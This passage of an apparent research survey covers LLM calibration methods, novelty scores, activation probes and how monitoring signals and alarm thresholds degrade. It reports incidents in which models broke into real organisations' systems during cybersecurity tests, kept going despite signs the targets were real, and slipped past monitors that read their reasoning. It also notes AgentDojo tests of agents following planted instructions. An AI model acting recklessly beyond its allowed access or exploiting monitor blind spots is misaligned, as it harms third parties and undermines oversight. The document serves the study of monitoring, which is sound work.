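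Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained three copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same data, one with SFT, one with GRPO and one with DPO. They tested the copies on seven tasks, including trivia and school maths. To measure confidence on multiple-choice tasks, they used the probability of the chosen option. For the other tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

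In these experiments, AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, not familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
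| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT clearly performed best. Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but both lowered ECE, and only DPO lowered AUROC. The starting model had already been trained with GRPO, so it may have lost much of its calibration before the experiment began. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that SFT repairs calibration than that GRPO harms it.

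### Confidence during RLVR

Ma and colleagues tracked confidence while they trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO. On AIME 2024, a difficult competition, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and varied less from answer to answer. Accuracy rose too, from 27.5% to 42.5%. The table gives averages over five maths tests.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
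| Token probabilities, before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities, after | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) fell, which Ma and colleagues say can happen simply because accuracy improves. To isolate overconfidence, they also measured the gap between confidence and accuracy only in groups of predictions where confidence was higher. This gap rose for token probabilities but fell for stated confidence. The table shows it exceeding ECE, which is impossible under their formula, so they probably averaged over those groups alone.

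The decline in AUROC is clearer. Both kinds of confidence became less useful for detecting mistakes, and stated confidence ended up barely better than chance. Lowering all the confidence scores by the same amount would not fix this.

### Answers presented as the model's own

A chat model's input labels its earlier replies as its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this label affects confidence by giving six post-trained models a question and one of its four possible answers. They presented the answer both as the model's previous reply and as part of the user's message, and each time asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct.

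The models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of the word "true", 18 when the model stated a percentage and 27 when it chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points.

The researchers presented all four options in turn, including ones the model would not have chosen. The confidences for a question should total 100%, since only one option can be right. They totalled between 198% and 315% on average when the options appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user. A simple fix is therefore to put the model's answer in a user message before asking about it, which lowered ECE by 10 to 26 points on average, depending on how the researchers measured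 confidence, without retraining.

The effect also appeared in maths problems and questions without listed options. But the researchers tested it only in post-trained models, so we don't know whether post-training causes it or whether a base model would also favour an answer labelled as its own.

### Training on facts the model does not know

SFT can also teach overconfidence if the example replies contain facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. Suppose a developer's examples give the opening dates of 1,000 obscure bridges, and the base model learned none of these dates in pretraining. SFT penalises the model for spreading its probability over many years, so it gradually memorises the dates. It may also learn to give a definite date whenever it is asked about an obscure bridge. For a bridge outside the examples, that date will almost certainly be wrong.

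Kalai and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues as showing that fine-tuning on new information can at first reduce hallucination and later increase it. Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn new facts more slowly than examples that fit what they already know, which helps to explain why hallucination increases only later, as the model memorises the new facts.

In 2024, Kang and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model tends to answer unfamiliar questions in the way its unfamiliar training examples were answered. It gives definite answers if those examples do, but learns to decline if the developer changes their replies to "I don't know". The problem therefore lies more in training replies that claim knowledge the model lacks than in the unfamiliar questions, and adding more examples with such replies could make it worse.

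Later work looked for training data that fits the model better. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) studied how a model's existing knowledge affects its calibration during fine-tuning, and proposed a way to correct calibration during training. Xie and colleagues trained their model on its own correct answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this raised accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%, while training on the dataset's original solutions lowered it to 83.1%. These problems test reasoning more than facts, so the drop may be due to an unfamiliar style of working rather than missing knowledge.

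### Rewarding accurate confidence

RLCR, which Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds confidence to the reward. The model states a confidence q along with its answer and receives:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability. Without the first term, the highest average reward would be −p(1 − p), which is zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model could then get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

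Something like this seems to have happened when Yang, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with a reward for calibration alone, following an earlier method called SaySelf (*Scaling with Confidence*, 2026). ECE fell from 0.134 to 0.060, but accuracy fell from 37% to 13%. With RLCR, accuracy rose to 43% and ECE was 0.072.

Models trained with RLCR can still be less accurate than those trained with ordinary RLVR. Ma and colleagues found that a model trained with RLCR got 32.8% of AIME 2024 problems right, compared with 40.0% for GRPO with stated confidence. They attribute this to a conflict between improving accuracy and reducing overconfidence. Another possible reason is that the reward formula gives the least incentive to improve on the hardest problems. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17 to the reward, but raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03.

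To avoid the conflict, Ma and colleagues rewarded the part of the reply that solves the problem separately from the part that states confidence. Their method, DCPO, had an average accuracy of 60.8%, about the same as GRPO, and an ECE of 0.128.

Xie and colleagues instead recommend a short round of SFT after reinforcement learning. They tested its practical value on trivia questions by letting the model look up documents whenever its confidence was below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up from only 25% to 31%, because most confidences were close to 0 or 1. After SFT, the same change in threshold increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%. At a threshold of 0.7, the model looked up 58% of the questions and gained 95% of the accuracy it would have gained by looking up all of them.

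### Do the repairs hold on other questions?

Temperature scaling leaves the model unchanged and divides its scores by a number T before softmax. With T = 2, the cat and dog scores of 4 and 1 become 2 and 0.5, and the share for "cat" falls from 0.95 to 0.82, but the answer is still "cat". Developers choose T using questions with known answers, so the result depends on which questions they use.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested this on four models trained with RLHF or DPO. They measured ECE on multiple-choice questions after fitting T either on similar questions or on data from a different domain. The last column shows results for CALM, their own method, which fine-tunes the model on the data from the different domain while discouraging concentrated probabilities.

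| Model | No repair | T fitted on similar questions | T fitted on a different domain | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.088 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.082 |

Temperature scaling worked well on similar questions, but a temperature from the different domain made two of the four models worse than no repair. CALM improved all four, though Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. Jin and colleagues also tried the calibration-aware fine-tuning proposed in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. On the different domain, every model fine-tuned this way had an ECE of at least 0.17, and two did worse than with no repair.

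The benefits of rewarding calibration carried over only partly to other kinds of test. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B on maths, science and logic problems, then tested it on similar problems and on two general exams, AGIEval and MMLU. Their method, C3RL, rewards correct answers and accurate confidence, and takes into account how often the original model got each question right. In the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) version, the model learned to state how accurate it had been over ten attempts. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for stated confidence.

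| Training | Similar problems | AGIEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.448 | 0.375 | 0.188 |
| RLVR | 0.285 | 0.377 | 0.239 |
| RLCR | 0.109 | 0.205 | 0.175 |
| C3RL | 0.076 | 0.154 | 0.092 |
| SFT | 0.098 | 0.105 | 0.098 |

RLCR's error nearly doubled on AGIEval but was still well below RLVR's. SFT held up best, but it got only 49% of AGIEval questions right, compared with 58% for RLCR. The ranking also depended on the model. With Llama 3.2 3B, C3RL had a higher error than RLCR on both the similar problems and AGIEval.

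Another approach uses a base model to estimate how confident a post-trained model should be. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0% using Gemma 3 12B. The method needs no labelled answers, so a developer could refit it whenever users start asking a new kind of question. But it relies on the base model's calibration, which may fail on questions unlike anything in the training text.

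The "different" questions in these tests still come from ordinary exams and datasets, and the models can answer many of them. When a question is about an invented species, a model should have almost no confidence in any specific answer. A repaired model might have confidence this low if such questions produce the same signs of doubt as difficult exam questions, such as several competing answers. But if one answer stands out because it fits a familiar species, the model could remain as confident as it was before the repair.

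## What this means for monitoring frontier models

A company that runs a language model for millions of people can't check every answer, so it needs a signal to pick out the answers worth checking. It could use the model's stated confidence, a novelty score computed from the model's internal activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next), or a separate detector trained on past traffic. Each could get weaker as the training or traffic data grow.

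### How each signal could weaken

Stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect, because the developer only has to ask the model for it. Its main weakness is that post-training can make a model more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones. Hedged wording is also an unreliable sign of error. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy. When Anthropic's models got a question wrong, they hedged 39% of the time, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. An operator who checked only hedged answers would have missed most of the errors by each company's models. The researchers did not count hedges in correct answers, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

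The operator also can't tell what to do from low confidence alone. Vashurin and colleagues match each part of a model's uncertainty to an action. If the question is incomplete, the model should ask for the missing details. If the model lacks knowledge, the developer can improve it. If the outcome is random, the model can only decline to answer.

A novelty score compares a new request's activations with stored activations from familiar requests. Retraining changes the model's activations, so the stored ones may no longer be a good reference. More varied traffic can also make unfamiliar requests harder to detect, because a wider range of activations then counts as normal.

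A separate detector that reads only text does not depend on the model's activations, so a model update need not affect it. But if the developer trains it on traffic logs, it may get worse as the logs grow, because larger logs are more likely to include unnoticed examples of the problems it should flag. This is one reason some nearest-neighbour detectors may have an optimal sample size. If the developer trains the detector on labelled incidents instead, it may learn to recognise only those kinds of incident.

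### When novelty scores rank inputs backwards

Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested a novelty score on a small language model. Nine numbers summarised how the activations for each text changed from layer to layer, and the score was the distance of those numbers from their average over a set of ordinary texts. When Saghir used the score to distinguish hateful tweets (unfamiliar) from ordinary tweets of similar length (familiar), the AUROC was 0.444, so the score tended to rank the hateful tweets as more familiar. A classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same nine numbers, so they contained useful information.

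The hateful tweets were centred further from the reference, but they were also more tightly clustered. Both matter, because for any group of texts:

average squared distance = (distance of the group's centre)² + spread around that centre

This formula suggests how more varied traffic could reverse a ranking. The score measures distances relative to the variation in the reference texts, so with nine features, familiar texts have an average squared distance of about 9. Suppose a new group has a centre term of 4 and a spread of 8, for a total of 12. If more varied traffic doubles the variance of the reference texts in every direction, the new group's total halves to 6. The new group now looks more ordinary than the familiar texts, which still average about 9.

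Saghir did not test this by varying the traffic, and average distances do not fully determine AUROC. The reversal was also far from universal. The score ranked spam and attempts to bypass a model's safety training in the right direction, and it was better than chance or inconclusive in ten other evaluations.

### Probes on new inputs and updated models

A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled activations to detect a particular problem, such as a harmful request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites 2025 work in which probes detected high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent. It says probes often do this earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that read text.

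Probes are not always the most accurate option. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that the model's output confidence detected hallucinations better than probes did in every model it tested with more than 410 million parameters. But the probes could flag hallucinations before the model wrote anything. On reasoning tasks, *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that scores adapted from novelty detection consistently beat a range of other methods.

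Classifiers trained on labelled data can also do worse on text from a new source. Saghir's classifier had AUROCs of 0.656 and 0.644 on new examples from its two training sources, but its AUROC on comments from a third source was 0.555, not clearly better than chance.

A probe can fail after a model update even on the same kind of input. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, updated the models and retested the unchanged probes. Some updates used quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. Others used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model through a small set of added weights, or QLoRA, which does the same to a quantised model.

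| Update | Probes whose AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | Probes with AUROC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 1–3% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 54% | 14% |

Probes for private information were the most fragile, and those for refusals the least. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information had usually moved rather than disappeared. Realigning the activations, which requires no new labels, repaired all 111 damaged probes that Duan tried it on. A developer should therefore recheck probes after fine-tuning, but may not have to train new ones.

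### A threshold that goes stale

Suppose a monitor sends every answer with a confidence below 0.80 to a person for review. The model's confidence is about 0.70 on unfamiliar requests and 0.92 on familiar ones, so the monitor works. After retraining, the figures are 0.85 and 0.97. The model is still less confident on unfamiliar requests, but no answer falls below 0.80, so the monitor sends nothing for review. The team might take the empty review queue as a sign that the new model makes fewer mistakes.

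AUROC would not reveal the problem, because it depends only on how the scores are ranked. The team has to reset the threshold, and it needs only familiar requests to do so. If 95% of those requests now score above 0.94, a threshold of 0.94 would catch the unfamiliar requests again and send 5% of the familiar ones to a person.

The team also needs enough familiar requests to set the threshold reliably. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum number for 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is no higher than α:

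n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

A team needs 59 familiar requests to be 95% confident that a monitor's false-alarm rate is at most 5%. The team sets the threshold at the most suspicious score among them. The true rate then exceeds 5% only if none of the 59 is among the most suspicious 5% of familiar requests, and the chance of that is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The requests must be independent, so 59 messages from one conversation would not be enough. They must also resemble the requests the monitor will receive in use.

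### Good rankings that make poor alarms

Even without retraining, a monitor with a high AUROC can miss the cases it is meant to catch. Gao tested several monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent reads text containing planted instructions and may follow them. One activation probe had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts. With its threshold set for 5% false alarms, it flagged none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions.

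Other monitors raised too many false alarms. Their thresholds were set for a 10% false-alarm rate, but the rate was 18.7% for the main activation probe and 20% for a text-only monitor. The tasks used to set the thresholds probably differed from the test tasks, since chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. The experiment used one 7-billion-parameter model, and Gao had planned for at least 40 positive cases, so the exact rates are uncertain.

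The false-alarm rate also depends on whether a developer counts single attempts or whole tasks. If an agent makes ten attempts at a harmless task and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A threshold that looks acceptable for single attempts could therefore interrupt two such tasks in five. Adjusting the threshold to reduce false alarms per task would also make the monitor miss more real problems.

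In another experiment, monitors predicted whether a model would refuse a request. They were tested on 762 requests that were not in the training data, with thresholds set for 5% false alarms. Even the better monitor, the activation probe, caught only 71% of refusals, while the text-based monitor caught 62%. Their AUROCs were 0.94 and 0.91.

### How to test for the problem

A developer can withhold some subjects from training to test whether extra data makes a signal worse. In *Anomaly-ranked confirmation slows new-class learning*, Sasli and Coughlin (2026) trained each classifier on every class but one, set the alarm to flag 1% of familiar inputs, and measured how much of the withheld class it flagged.

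To measure the effect of more data, a developer could extend this test:

1. Withhold several classes or topics, some similar to the remaining ones and some very different.
2. Train on 1%, 10% and 100% of the remaining data, using several random samples at the smaller sizes.
3. Set an alarm threshold for the model trained on the least data, and keep it fixed.
4. For every model, measure AUROC, FPR95 and the fixed-threshold miss rate, which is the share of withheld inputs that the old threshold accepts as familiar.
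5. Repeat the measurements after each training stage, such as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The developer should also vary the detector's reference data separately from the model's training data. Otherwise, a decline could come from either.

The three measures help to distinguish a stale threshold from a worse ranking.

| AUROC | FPR95 | Miss rate at the old threshold | Likely problem |
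|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Rises | The threshold is stale and needs resetting |
| Steady | Rises | Rises or falls | More unfamiliar inputs look like typical familiar ones |
| Falls | Rises | Usually rises | The ranking is worse, and a new threshold won't restore it |

Withholding a topic from a frontier model's pretraining would be very expensive. A developer could instead withhold topics from smaller models and test the largest one on invented subjects. The familiar and unfamiliar texts should also be of similar length. In Saghir's tests, one detector's AUROC on spam fell from 0.919 to 0.530 when the spam and ordinary messages were of similar length.

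### Detectors that recognise the test set

Developers sometimes fit a detector on examples of unfamiliar inputs. The usual check is to fit it on half of a dataset and test it on the other half. This check would expose a detector that had memorised individual images, but not one that had learned to recognise the dataset they came from.

*Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) compares detectors fitted on part of the test dataset with detectors fitted only on other unfamiliar datasets. The table gives AUROC for classifiers trained on CIFAR-100.

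| What the detector used | Fitted on the test dataset | Fitted on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| A formula with nothing to fit | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| 13 measures that hide which class an image resembles | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| All the image features | 0.945 | 0.747 |

The usual check inflated AUROC by almost 20 points for the detector that used all the features. On datasets it was not trained on, this detector did worse than the formula that used no unfamiliar images. On ImageNet, the check inflated AUROC by about 7 points.

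For detectors that take a weighted sum of features, Lee and Kang derive the loss of separation:

loss = L × (1 − cos θ)

L is the distance between the average familiar image and the average image in the test dataset, measured relative to normal variation. θ is the angle between the direction of the test dataset and that of the other datasets. If L is 2, a detector fitted on the test dataset would have an AUROC of about 0.92. When the detector has no information about which class an image resembles, cos θ averages 0.91, and at that value fitting on the other datasets would give an AUROC of 0.90. When the detector has that information, cos θ averages 0.42, and the AUROC would fall to 0.72.

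Lee and Kang found no inflation when they tuned a single number on a validation dataset, and the inflation shrank as they fitted detectors on more datasets. A detector trained on past incidents would therefore probably benefit more from new kinds of incident than from more examples of the same kinds. The developer should test it on a kind of incident left out of its training.

### Detectors that flag the easiest examples

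The inputs that a detector flags can also be unrepresentative of a new class. Sasli and Coughlin found that when a detector flags some members of a class, they tend to be the ones that a classifier learns most easily. One of their datasets, Gravity Spy, contains 22 kinds of glitch recorded by gravitational-wave observatories. After training on one random example of a new kind, a classifier recognised 69% of the members that the detector had flagged but only 24% of the others.

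This matters if a team uses flagged traffic as training data. When the researchers labelled the 20 members of each new class that the detector ranked highest and added them to the training set, the classifier recognised 66% of the class, compared with 82% when they used 20 random members. The detector had to choose about 18 examples to match the result of ten random ones.

A team that tests the updated classifier only on flagged examples would therefore overestimate how well it recognises the class. Labelling random members of the class would be better, but they are hard to find when the class is rare. Sasli and Coughlin instead used the detector to find two members and retrained the classifier. They then chose further examples at random from those the updated classifier flagged. This recovered 63% of the lost performance on Gravity Spy and 72% on CIFAR-100, but did not help with heart recordings.

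### Signs that a model recognises but does not act on

Monitoring can also fail when a model has the evidence it needs but does not act on it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident. Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it now concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

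The clearest evidence came from Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident, without the surrounding context, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

This comparison exaggerates the effect of context, because the copies had to answer the question and the original model did not. But Anthropic also paused the recorded incident at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of answers soon after it settled on its plan, but in about 15% by its 250th action.

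Recognising the evidence was not enough to stop the model either. Anthropic replayed the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of them. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from following the original route.

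A monitor that relies on a model's account of its situation can make the same mistake. Anthropic found that monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its new monitors that block harmful actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably.

The assessment shows a failure to act on signs of an unexpected situation, but not that more training data caused that failure. Anthropic found no single cause. Biased reasoning did not become more common during reinforcement learning, and it generally declined across production models. More training aimed at good behaviour also reduced it in a separate test.

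### Right once or right every time

A high average score can also hide rare errors. The questions in *Humanity's First Exam* come in families of four similar versions. Kelly and colleagues asked each question six times and estimated how often a model would answer all four versions correctly on four tries each. The five best models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try, but would get all 16 answers right for only 86% of families on average. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 91% and 63%.

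If errors occurred at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The best models did much better, so their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. Checking repeated answers to the same question for disagreement may not reveal those errors.

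Comparing a model with a second one may not reveal its errors, because both can fail on the same question. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors. The exam containing these questions does not measure novelty, and its questions were selected from those that earlier models had got wrong. It still shows why testers should ask several versions of a question about a withheld topic, and ask each more than once.

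### If fewer inputs are unfamiliar

Broader training could make the problem less important. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to summarise news that receives a cooking recipe. The recipe is unfamiliar to that model, but a frontier model has seen many recipes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, says that very large models generalise impressively, though their training data still limit them. It also reports that fine-tuning Llama models on familiar data can improve their detection of unfamiliar text.

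Suppose broader training reduces the share of unfamiliar requests from 1% to 0.1%. The table shows the results if the monitor still misses 10% of unfamiliar requests, and if it gets worse and misses 50%. In every case, it wrongly flags 5% of familiar requests.

| Per million requests | Before | After, same monitor | After, worse monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar requests | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
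| Unfamiliar requests missed | 1,000 | 100 | 500 |
| False alarms | 49,500 | 49,950 | 49,950 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 15% | 1.8% | 1.0% |

Even with the worse monitor, the number of missed requests halves. Broader training can therefore make a system safer overall while making its monitor less effective, as long as the remaining failures are not much more harmful than the old ones.

But the remaining failures would be harder to find. A reviewer would see about 99 false alarms for every real one and might start to dismiss every alarm. Measuring the miss rate would also take more work, because a team would have to check about 40,000 randomly sampled requests to find 40 unfamiliar ones, compared with about 4,000 before the broader training.

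Some of those failures may also come from requests that look familiar. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues studied, the model had answered the well-known version of a question or accepted a false premise. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had changed. Training on more examples of the original riddle could make that mistake more likely, and a novelty score might stay low despite the change, because almost every word is familiar.
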